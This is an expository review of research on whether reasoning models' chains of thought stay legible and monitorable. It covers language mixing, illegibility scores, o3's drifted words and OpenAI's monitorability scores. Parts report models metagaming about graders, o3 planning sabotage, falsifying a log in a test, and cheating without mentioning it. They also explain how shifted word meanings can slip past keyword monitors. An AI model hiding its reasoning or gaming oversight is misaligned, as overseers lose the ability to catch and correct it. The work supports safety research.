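Li and colleagues got a result more favourable to mixing languages. When they made QwQ-32B-Preview reason only in Chinese about Chinese questions, its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved its accuracy on fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam. Without the restriction, the model tended to switch to English on these questions.

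Li and colleagues then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activations whether a switch would help. Using these predictions to block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the first test and 2.9 on the second, though the gains varied a lot between random splits of the data. The results fit the claim that some switches help and others are habits the model would do better without. They fit this weaker claim better than the researchers' description of mixing as a deliberate strategy. The researchers acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself disrupt a model's reasoning, which would make mixing look more useful than it is.

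Wang and colleagues looked for an internal cause using the logit lens, a technique that takes the activations in a middle layer and works out which token the model would produce if it stopped there. For Hindi questions, most layers of the distilled Llama favoured tokens in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both inside the model and in its written reasoning.

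Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing reflects the model's internal preferences. Across three models and two languages, the correlations between internal and written use of a script ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1, but each was calculated from only seven difficulty levels. The layers used to measure internal use also produce the written text, so some agreement is unavoidable. If they are right, a model that switches to English is moving towards the most familiar part of its human prior, even though its reasoning becomes harder for a Hindi speaker to read.

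### The illegibility scores and the rerun

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reports reasoning text much stranger than mixed-language text, which at least has real words in a sensible order. Jose gave R1 and other models graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, and had GPT-4o score the reasoning for illegibility. R1 averaged 4.30, with many scores of 7 or more. One of its texts contained the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

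Jose reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host open models. Mistakes in how a host sets up the software or hardware can change what the model writes. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three answers to each. The only change was the host, from Targon to Novita.

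| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scores of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No answer in the rerun scored above 5. The Targon column comes from Jose's stored data, which gives a lower share of very illegible answers than the 29.4% in the published paper. The difference doesn't affect the comparison.

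The accuracy figures help show which host was at fault. Jose had suspected that R1 looked more legible on some hosts because they served a compressed version, with less precise numbers. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts used the same 8-bit compression. The more legible version also answered more questions correctly, whereas a damaged copy of the model would be expected to answer fewer.

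The gap was widest where the original reasoning had been least legible. On questions with an average illegibility of at least 7, 78% of the Targon answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the Novita answers. Choosing the questions by Targon's least legible output probably exaggerates this gap, but it doesn't affect the difference across all 100 questions. A direct comparison with DeepSeek's own servers was impossible because the company no longer offered R1 there.

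Jose accepted the criticism, replying that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". Jose added that the right check would have been to test R1's performance on each host rather than rely on OpenRouter's labels.

Jose still defends part of the work, including evidence that models make some use of illegible reasoning. When Jose cut off the reasoning of another model, QwQ-32B, at the point where it became illegible, accuracy fell. Jose also argues that garbled text could help a model more than no text at all, even if clear text would help it more. If so, the model could be using reasoning that a monitor can't read. nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun compared garbled reasoning with clear reasoning but didn't test removing the garbled text.

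Serving faults can affect closed models too. Anthropic's *a postmortem of three recent issues* describes a misconfiguration in August 2025 that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people who asked Claude questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Anyone who saw only the text could easily have mistaken this for language mixing caused by training.

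A researcher who sees strange text therefore needs to rule out a server fault before attributing it to training, for example by checking the model's accuracy on a second host. The same caution applies to R1-Zero's odd figures in the mixing study, since Li and colleagues also accessed DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter, though they ran the Qwen and QwQ models themselves.

### What the judge was scoring

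*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reports another failed attempt to reproduce the R1 result. GPT-4o gave similar scores when it regraded the original texts, so a change in the judge does not explain the difference. The worst new text, which scored 5, was a long, repetitive attempt at an organic chemistry problem, tiring to read but written in ordinary sentences. This rerun also used Novita, so the two reruns do not show how R1 behaves on a range of hosts.

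QwQ's high illegibility scores reappeared, but other language models scored the same texts very differently. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and GPT-4o was much more likely to give a high illegibility score to reasoning with at least 100 Chinese characters. But a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, translated a sample of the foreign-language passages and rated almost all of them coherent. Reasoning that contained hesitation or reversals also tended to score as less legible, although a monitor can follow a sentence such as "Wait maybe I messed up".

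This weakens Jose's remaining evidence as well. If some of the reasoning that Jose cut off was coherent Chinese, a fall in accuracy is unsurprising and doesn't show that QwQ was using gibberish. It is harder to rerun the experiment on R1-Zero, whose training makes it the most interesting case, because the model is no longer available through an API and is expensive to run privately.

### DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand

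The reasoning text of DeepSeek V3.2, a later model, looks more like a new language forming. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model starts with nearly complete sentences. As it continues, it increasingly drops verbs such as "is" and "are", leaves out spaces after commas and shortens the animals' names. Occasionally a Chinese word appears in the middle of an English sentence.

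DeepSeek penalised long reasoning during training, so an obvious explanation is that the model invented a code to save tokens. The abbreviations don't fit that explanation well:

| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

One later passage of this shorthand takes 92 tokens, but only 89 with the abbreviations written out in full. Abbreviating common words saves a person keystrokes, but it doesn't usually reduce the number of tokens a model generates, because most of those words are already single tokens.

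People do abbreviate like this when they take notes. The Chinese text also contains typical human typing mistakes. In one case, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 (roughly, "don't know either"). The last characters are both pronounced *dào*, and many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing a character from a list, so they can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't use a keyboard, so it most likely learned the error from text that people typed.

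The shorthand therefore looks like imitation of hurried human notes. But the token counts cover only a few words and one passage, and they test only the abbreviations, not omitted words. Leaving out "is" does save a token, so the length penalty may well have made the note-taking style more common, even though the style came from human text.

Such notes can be hard for other people to read, even though the model has stayed close to human data. People disagree about whether the odder vocabulary in some of OpenAI's models has a similar origin.

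### Transfer utility: can a weaker model use the reasoning?

A rating from a language model mixes up several things, as the QwQ scores show. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested legibility by whether a weaker reader could make use of the text. They gave a small model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning, let it continue, and recorded whether it reached the right answer. They repeated this with longer and longer parts. Transfer utility is the average accuracy over all the cut-off points:

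T = (1/n) × [a(x₁) + a(x₂) + … + a(xₙ)]

Here a(x) is the small model's accuracy after it has seen the first x% of the steps, and n is the number of cut-off points. Suppose the small model's accuracy is 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% at cut-off points of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The transfer utility is then 67.5%. With steps from a second strong model, the accuracies might be 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%, for a transfer utility of 32.5%. In both cases the small model usually gets the right answer after seeing all the steps, but the second model's early steps don't help it much.

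A model could score well by stating the answer in its first line, so Roytburg and colleagues also measured how evenly the small model's first successes were spread over the text. When they left out every part that already contained the answer, the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

Twelve open-weight models each worked on the same 7,033 problems in mathematics, science and logic, producing 84,396 pieces of reasoning. Only reasoning that led to a correct answer counted towards transfer utility. The readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion. The table shows nine of the 12 models, with 1 as the best rank.

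| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues summarise this by saying that the most capable and the most efficient models rank lowest. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, and of Magistral-Small, one of the briefest. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, the most accurate models after the two GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third. Overall, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.39.

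Length correlated more strongly, at 0.68. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716, giving a weaker reader far more intermediate steps. The ranking remained similar after a statistical adjustment for length, so length does not fully explain it. R1's high rank suggests that training on correct answers need not produce reasoning that only a strong model can use.

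The researchers then asked weak models to judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct. In mathematics, when the weak models flagged an error, they were more often right if the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was about 0.9, both for errors the researchers had inserted and for the reasoning models' own mistakes. In science, the correlation disappeared after the adjustment for length, and for the models' own mistakes it had been negative even before the adjustment. A small model can check a line of algebra from the text alone, but it may not know whether a stated fact about chemistry is true.

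These are correlations across a dozen models, so they don't show that raising a model's transfer utility would make it easier to monitor. Roytburg and colleagues also didn't test human readers, who might prefer one of Gemma's short solutions to thousands of tokens from Kimi.

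## New word meanings in OpenAI's reasoning models, and the dispute over their cause

Some of the strangest published reasoning text comes from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. The text is mostly English, but some words appear far more often than in human writing, and others have new meanings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read the full text through joint work with OpenAI.

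### "Disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow"

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Bronson Schoen of Apollo and colleagues (2025), compared how often words occurred in o3's reasoning and in web text from 2017, before language models wrote much of the web. "Disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" were among the extreme outliers. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous researcher 1a3orn (2025), reports that another outlier, "marinade", was 8,344 times as common as in normal text when o3 answered science questions, and 6,943 times as common in tests of its alignment. "Overshadow" reached about 60,000 times its web rate on the science questions.

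One passage reads "but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Another repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times. Then the model writes "Ok I'm going insane" and returns to the task in fairly ordinary English.

In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen estimated that the words make sense about a third of the time. "Illusions", for example, can refer to a false appearance of passing a test, which is close to its dictionary meaning. Schoen's team first hoped to write a glossary but found that the meanings depended too much on context.

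According to the same interview, the words were at first about as common as in web text, then became much more common during capabilities training, the reinforcement learning that makes a model better at tasks. OpenAI did this training before any safety training.

### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator"

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies metagaming in checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in that capabilities training. The paper defines metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about which upgrades it would like, and then has to send a copy of its answers to a safety board. It metagames when it wonders whether a hidden evaluation will compare the two versions.

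Across five such tests, the researchers tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Early checkpoints rarely used these words, but later ones used them more, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. In one test, a repeated game, "scoreboard" could mean the game's own tally, but over training it increasingly meant whatever was grading the model.

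"Redwood" changed in a similar way. The word comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but o3 used it for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. In the five tests it appeared more often than "OpenAI". This can mislead people who read the text literally. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but wrongly attributed it to Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may not have been a mistake, because "Redwood" may only have meant some kind of safety test.

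### Why a change of meaning is harder to spot than gibberish

The comparison with web text found "disclaim" and "illusions" automatically, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find "watchers" and the other words for overseers.

A filter that looks for words thousands of times more common than on the web will flag "marinade", but it can miss a word whose meaning has shifted. Suppose an early checkpoint writes "scoreboard" 10 times per million words, nine times for a scoreboard in the task and once for the grader. A later checkpoint writes it 40 times per million words, including 30 times for the grader. Its use for the grader has risen thirtyfold, but the word is only four times as common overall, so the filter misses it.

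Human readers can also miss a new meaning. They can tell that they haven't understood "vantage illusions parted", but a sentence about looking "plausible to watchers", which o3 wrote while planning to sabotage a task, is grammatical and seems clear. To know who the watchers are, a reader has to check whether the scenario contains any, and has to repeat the check for each use because the old and new meanings can occur in the same text. This is semantic drift, as when the translation agents began to write "punk" for "child", but here there is no human translation to compare the text with.

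A monitor that searches for "grader" or "reward" will miss a model that calls the same thing an aggregator. Even when a monitor flags a passage, the ambiguous wording makes it hard to prove what the model meant. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that ruling out innocent readings of apparently misaligned reasoning was probably the most time-consuming part of the 2025 study.

### Other scripts in GPT-5.3-Codex

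A later OpenAI model shows a different change that is much easier to count, in its use of non-Latin scripts such as Chinese or Cyrillic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives Apollo's figures for how much of each model's reasoning was in these scripts.

| Model | Share of reasoning tokens | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 (Robin Alpha version) | 0.012% | 8,300 |
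| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The share is 34 times that of GPT-5 and 46 times that of the GPT-5.2 version. Apollo found that the foreign words often fitted the meaning of the surrounding English sentence, so a bilingual reader or a translation program could probably understand many of them. The foreign words were more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into loops.

These figures show that unusual language in OpenAI's reasoning text continued after o3 and that it can increase sharply from one model to the next. They do not measure changes in meaning, and they miss foreign words in Latin script, such as French or Spanish ones.

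### Schoen's explanation: nothing holds the language in place

Schoen argues that outcome-only reinforcement learning produces semantic drift by default. The reward depends only on the result, so nothing corrects a word that drifts from its normal use. Schoen compares the resulting text to hurried notes on a phone, which make sense to the writer but become hard for anyone else to read.

Chance alone can start the process. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem and nine are correct. The word "illusions" happens to appear in three of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.5625, so each correct answer is 0.4375 above average and each wrong one is 0.5625 below. For the four answers that contain the word, these differences add up to +0.75. An algorithm such as GRPO therefore makes "illusions"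 more likely, even though the word didn't help solve the problem.

Training on the next problem may happen to make the word less likely. But if the word tends to appear alongside good reasoning, training will mostly make it more likely. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks and keeps wearing them. Once a word is common, the model may also learn to use it for something. Schoen's best guess is that this is how "illusions" came to make sense some of the time.

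The checkpoints are the best evidence for Schoen's view, because the words became more common and changed meaning during capabilities training itself. Schoen also cites two models from other developers. DeepSeek found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read. Meta reports that gibberish from its coding model, CWM, usually declines early in reinforcement learning but can increase later, when some answers that contain it happen to succeed.

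This evidence is limited. The o3 study followed one training run and had no comparison run that kept the model's language from changing. R1-Zero mixed languages, which is different from giving "scoreboard" a new meaning. Outsiders also don't know whether o3's training included a KL penalty.

The word counts give little support to the more alarming possibility that o3 was hiding its thoughts from people. If it were, its writing should be stranger when it reasons about deception than when it does chemistry, but "marinade" was about 20% more common on the science questions than in the alignment tests.

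### Do the odd words do anything?

If a new vocabulary helped o3 think, further training would tend to strengthen it. If the words do nothing, developers could remove them with little loss. 1a3orn suggests testing this by deleting the words and measuring accuracy. A large fall would suggest that the words carry part of the reasoning, rather than being leftovers, as little or no fall would suggest. Bursts of nonsense might instead help the model break out of a repetitive line of thought. In that case the odd words should come in long blocks, and deleting them should lower accuracy somewhat.

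Arun Jose, who studied illegible reasoning in open-weight models, expects performance to fall slightly. Jose warns that a fall would be hard to interpret, because a model may do worse simply when its text looks different from usual.

nostalgebraist tried a different test and gave o3 a string of its own favourite words to explain. The model treated the string as a puzzle. It counted letters, tried ciphers and looked for hidden messages. Then it fell into a loop and wrote out one 14-word phrase 14 times, without ever connecting its own repetition with the words it was trying to explain. nostalgebraist concludes that the loops are, at best, a very inefficient way to compute anything.

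Schoen agrees about the loops but not about every use of the words. A model may treat text in a user's message very differently from text in its own reasoning, so a model that fails to explain a word in a user's message may still be able to use it in its reasoning. In Schoen's example, "watchers might check", deleting "watchers" would remove part of the thought.

### The alternative: the starting point sets the style

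nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think that how a model reasons after reinforcement learning depends mainly on how it reasoned before. Between general training on text and reinforcement learning, developers often add a stage called mid-training, which uses selected material and can include worked reasoning from earlier models. On this view, a model that begins with clear reasoning will mostly keep it, and o3 is an outlier that came out of an unusually loose training process.

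Their main evidence is how other companies' models write. nostalgebraist has read reasoning from many model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and found nothing as strange as o3's, even in models that are more capable or probably had more reinforcement learning. On one organic chemistry question, R1 wrote in plain English that it might have misread the name of a molecule, while o3 soon lapsed into "vantage" and "illusions". The human origin of DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand also supports their view.

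nostalgebraist also sees similar verbal tics in OpenAI's final answers. One GPT-5.2 chat model kept announcing how gently or firmly it was about to speak, often in a heading. If overused phrases turn up throughout a company's models, the cause may lie in that company's methods and not in reinforcement learning generally.

The checkpoints count against the simplest version of this view. If o3 used these words at close to their web-text rates when capabilities training began, it can't just have copied a heavy use of "marinade" from its mid-training data. The starting point could still matter indirectly. For example, if a model has seen a lot of clear reasoning, random changes during training may take longer to alter how it writes.

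1a3orn also doubts that the new meanings are significant, and regards "watchers" for a grader as ordinary jargon, far from a new language. Schoen replies that nobody is claiming a new language, only that familiar words can change meaning enough to make a monitor's job harder. The checkpoint study supports that claim.

Part of the argument concerns what would count as evidence. nostalgebraist objects that Schoen can explain any readable model by supposing that its developer secretly rewarded clear reasoning, while Schoen objects that the other side can attribute any unreadable model to a developer's mistake. Both complaints are fair, because developers rarely publish exactly what they did to the reasoning text.

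### Length penalties

Developers often penalise long reasoning because every token costs money. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives these penalties as one reason to expect reasoning to become harder to monitor, since they encourage models to compress it. Schoen also expects them to cause some compression, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining" (a linter checks code for errors).

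A length penalty could favour "watchers" over "the people who may be checking this answer", but it is a poor explanation for the rest of o3's text. As Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution, reasoning models often copy out the whole question before starting on it, and o3 repeats the same few words in long loops. Strong pressure to be brief should eliminate that repetition first.

In the checkpoint study, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming rose steadily in a test where the model could falsify a log, while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. So the model wasn't reasoning about its graders more often just because it was writing more. If compression were driving the changes, one would also expect the text to get shorter over that period, and it didn't.

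### Habits passed from one model to the next

"Marinade" and "illusions" also appear in METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained these models partly on o3's reasoning, so they copied its vocabulary. This is plausible, since models that imitate another model's reasoning can also pick up its language mixing. The shared vocabulary could also come from a base model that the later models may share with o3. OpenAI has not confirmed either explanation.

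If 1a3orn is right, OpenAI's models are not independent evidence about what reinforcement learning does. Finding "illusions" in three related models would count as only one observation, because the models would have picked it up from the same source.

Inheritance can explain why a habit spreads but not how it began, and some habits seem to be new. From GPT-5 onwards, OpenAI's models sometimes replace the last word of a sentence with a blank space and quotation marks. GPT-5.3-Codex used far more non-Latin script than the two earlier models Apollo compared it with. Other habits may have faded. Two chains of thought OpenAI published from GPT-5.2 contained none of o3's odd words, though two examples are too few to establish a trend.

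### What safety training did to o3's text

After capabilities training, OpenAI gave o3 safety training that included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought. This shaped the reasoning directly, so one might expect it to make the text tidier.

Schoen reports that o3 already used words such as "Myself" and "Redwood" with its own meanings before safety training, but that long repetitions like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer then. The worst repetitions seem to have come from the safety training, which surprised Schoen. The public evidence is limited because Apollo and OpenAI have released only a few full transcripts from before that training. Nobody has explained why the supervised examples used in it would have this effect.

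Odd words became more common and words changed meaning during capabilities training, but most of the degenerate repetition came later. The repetition in the released o3 is therefore poor evidence of how outcome-only training affects language. nostalgebraist accepts this distinction but still finds the earlier o3's reasoning less legible than any other model's, including R1-Zero's.

It also shows that training directly on reasoning text doesn't always make that text more readable, which matters for the comparison with Anthropic's Claude models.

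### The comparison with Claude

Claude's reasoning usually reads like ordinary English. Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found it notably more legible than the reasoning of R1, R1-Zero and QwQ. The real gap may be smaller, because a faulty server probably explains R1's bad scores, and QwQ's were partly due to its writing coherent Chinese. Still, few people dispute that Claude's reasoning is easier to read than o3's.

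Both nostalgebraist and 1a3orn treat Claude's readable reasoning as evidence that strong reasoning doesn't require strange language. They are right about that, whatever made Claude readable. Schoen doesn't disagree, and says a developer can have both good performance and clear text if it is willing to train for clear text. They disagree about what happens when a developer doesn't train for it. Claude is a bad test case for that question because Anthropic's training signals have reached its reasoning in several ways.

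According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly supervised reasoning text during reinforcement learning until the Claude 4.5 models. It then stopped, but the newer models still began by imitating reasoning from older ones. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures about other cases:

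- For Claude Opus 4, the training process could see the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.
- For Claude Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.
- For Claude Mythos Preview, a separate error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

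Such exposure can lead training to reward reasoning that looks sensible and well behaved. Later models may learn from the reasoning of affected models, so the effect can continue after the error is fixed.

It is unclear how much these accidents contributed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that Claude's training has in effect put a lot of pressure on its reasoning, but that the accidents were not the main cause. Greenblatt believes Claude doesn't separate its reasoning from its answers very sharply, so training that polishes the answers also polishes the reasoning. nostalgebraist doubts that a grader with no instructions about the reasoning would do much to make it legible, and points to o3's safety training as a case where direct pressure backfired. Schoen answers that the two kinds of pressure differ, because o3 was trained to imitate supervised examples while Claude's reasoning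 was exposed to a reward.

The Claude 4.5 models may offer some support to both sides. Their reasoning stayed readable after Anthropic stopped supervising it directly, as one would expect if the starting point matters. But they started from the reasoning of models that had received such supervision, which may be why the starting point was readable.

By contrast, Redwood Research credits OpenAI with apparently keeping the chain of thought out of its reward calculation. The two companies therefore differ in whether the chain of thought could affect the reward, as well as in their base models, mid-training data, reinforcement learning and safety training. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

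Readable reasoning can also be less candid. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that, among the models the UK AI Security Institute tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable was the least likely to mention the cheating in its reasoning. Schoen therefore worries more about polished reasoning than about messy reasoning. Schoen also mentions user complaints that Fable, like OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, develops its own terms during long tasks.

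### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A controlled experiment would start with one base model and change one thing at a time. Researchers would train one copy to imitate clear, ordinary reasoning and another to imitate reasoning full of o3's odd words. Both would then get the same long course of reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with a reward that depended only on the result. Some runs would add a length penalty, and others would let the reward also depend on the reasoning in 8% of episodes. Finally, the researchers would give half of the models safety training and the rest an equal amount of unrelated training.

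The researchers would repeat each run several times with different random choices. At every checkpoint, people who didn't know which run a text came from would read a random sample of texts and record what the important words referred to, because word counts alone would miss another case like "scoreboard", in which a word takes on a new meaning.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
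| Nothing holds the language in place | Meanings change even after a clear start, with different words in different runs |
| The starting point sets the style | Clear reasoning stays clear, and odd reasoning stays odd |
| Length penalties cause the change | Meanings change much more in runs with the penalty |
| Later models inherit habits | Only the copy that imitated o3's style uses o3's words |
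| Safety training causes the repetition | Loops become common only after safety training |
| Exposure to the reward keeps Claude readable | The language changes less in runs where the reward sees some of the reasoning |

Several of these could be true at once, and the experiment would show how large each effect is.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The March 2026 study comes closest, but it followed the checkpoints of one model and did not vary the training. Academic groups could run a smaller version on an open-weight model. A positive result would be informative, but if the language did not change, the training might have been too short to reproduce what happened in o3. A full-scale test would probably have to come from a company that trains such models.

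## When reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor, and when it does not

Odd vocabulary matters to an overseer mainly if it stops a monitor from catching something. Researchers can test this by giving a monitor a model's reasoning and counting how often it correctly detects a particular behaviour. In these tests, ordinary reinforcement learning has often done little harm to detection and has sometimes improved it. The clearest reported fall in detection, in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, seems to have more to do with how little the model needs to write than with strange language.

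### G-mean squared

Most of these studies use OpenAI's monitorability score, called g-mean squared:

g² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases caught, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good cases passed. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product.

Suppose researchers add a hint to 200 questions and the hint changes 40 of the model's answers. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and tries to identify the answers that changed because of the hint. It flags 30 of the 40, and wrongly flags 16 of the other 160. Its true positive rate is 0.75 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.675. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 80% of cases but would score zero, because its true positive rate would be zero.

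A monitor that ignored the reasoning and flagged half the cases at random would score 0.25 on average (0.5 × 0.5), the most that random flagging can achieve. A score far below that usually means the monitor gives the same verdict almost every time. For example, if the reasoning rarely mentions the hint, a monitor might pass every innocent case but catch only 6% of the others, which would give it a score of 0.06.

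Chance can also distort the score. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an answer may change after a hint for unrelated reasons, leaving the monitor nothing to find. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for the score, along with a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to this noise.

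### OpenAI's evaluation suite

OpenAI's suite, published in December 2025, has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In intervention tests, researchers change something about the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that one can solve only with certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor must work out which steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

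Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but monitorability scores were very low on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) that used real-life moral dilemmas.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped, especially when the original reasoning was brief. This helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not its new reasoning, so the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies to the user.

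Besides limits on length, OpenAI had two reasons to expect reinforcement learning to make reasoning harder to monitor. A model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low reward, and noise in the training updates may cause random drift, as Schoen suggests happened with o3's "illusions". But in two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI notes that two runs can't rule out harm from much longer training.

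This result is compatible with o3's odd vocabulary, because a monitor can often find evidence of one behaviour without understanding every sentence.

Model size had a clearer effect. OpenAI first trained a family of models to predict text (pretraining), using amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the small model requires extra computation and perhaps sacrifices a little accuracy, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

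This is probably because a larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen inside the network. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The tests of ability also resembled the training tasks, so the tax might be higher on unfamiliar work.

### Early gains that stall

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied the early rise in more detail, using two small open-weight models: Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Training rewarded only correct answers and formatting, so any gain in monitorability was a side effect.

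The researchers trained copies of each model with GRPO for 800 steps on different data. Some copies trained on instruction-following tasks, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys constraints such as a required number of paragraphs. At intervals, the researchers tested each copy with hints while a larger language model monitored its reasoning. The table gives changes in g-mean squared, averaged over both models and over tests in science, code, medicine and general facts.

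| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction-following only | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code only | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics only | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are probably a little high, because they use the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, and some checkpoints will look good by chance. The averages also hide some declines in monitorability. After training only on science, Qwen3-4B was slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on code and on a test for deliberate underperformance.

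Varied data helped most in the later steps, and instruction-following data helped throughout. Xiong and colleagues also tried adding instruction-following at the end, with 600 steps on everything else followed by 600 on instructions alone. These are the highest scores that each kind of training reached:

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
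| All except instruction-following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All types | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| All except instruction-following, then instruction-following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

The two-stage copies had 1,200 steps of training instead of 800, which may account for part of their lead. Training on instruction-following also seems to work better when added to other training than on its own. On the smaller model, training only on instruction-following gave the lowest score in the table and made the model considerably worse at other tasks.

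Getting better at tasks did not reliably make a model easier to monitor. In mathematics, ability and monitorability rose together in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but moved in opposite directions in Qwen3-4B. Skill at following instructions was also a poor predictor of monitorability among copies that had not been trained to follow them. Xiong and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement in monitorability to the instruction-following training itself, and suggest that practice in meeting strict constraints makes a model's reasoning more consistent with its answers.

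### Why narrower answers can be easier to monitor

Reinforcement learning usually concentrates a model's probability on fewer kinds of answer, as the pass@k experiments showed. Xiong and colleagues think this narrowing explains much of the gain in monitorability that occurs without training for it. Checkpoints with lower entropy were usually more monitorable, and the correlation between entropy and monitorability was −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. On their account, the model settles into a few consistent patterns of reasoning, which a monitor can read more easily than many varied ones.

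Training on difficult problems gave some support to this idea. When the smaller model practised on mathematics problems that it rarely solved, training had few rewarded answers to reinforce. The model's average monitorability was 0.21, compared with 0.39 after practice on easy problems, and its monitorability on mathematics tests was only 0.06. The model also learned less mathematics from the hard problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of narrowing.

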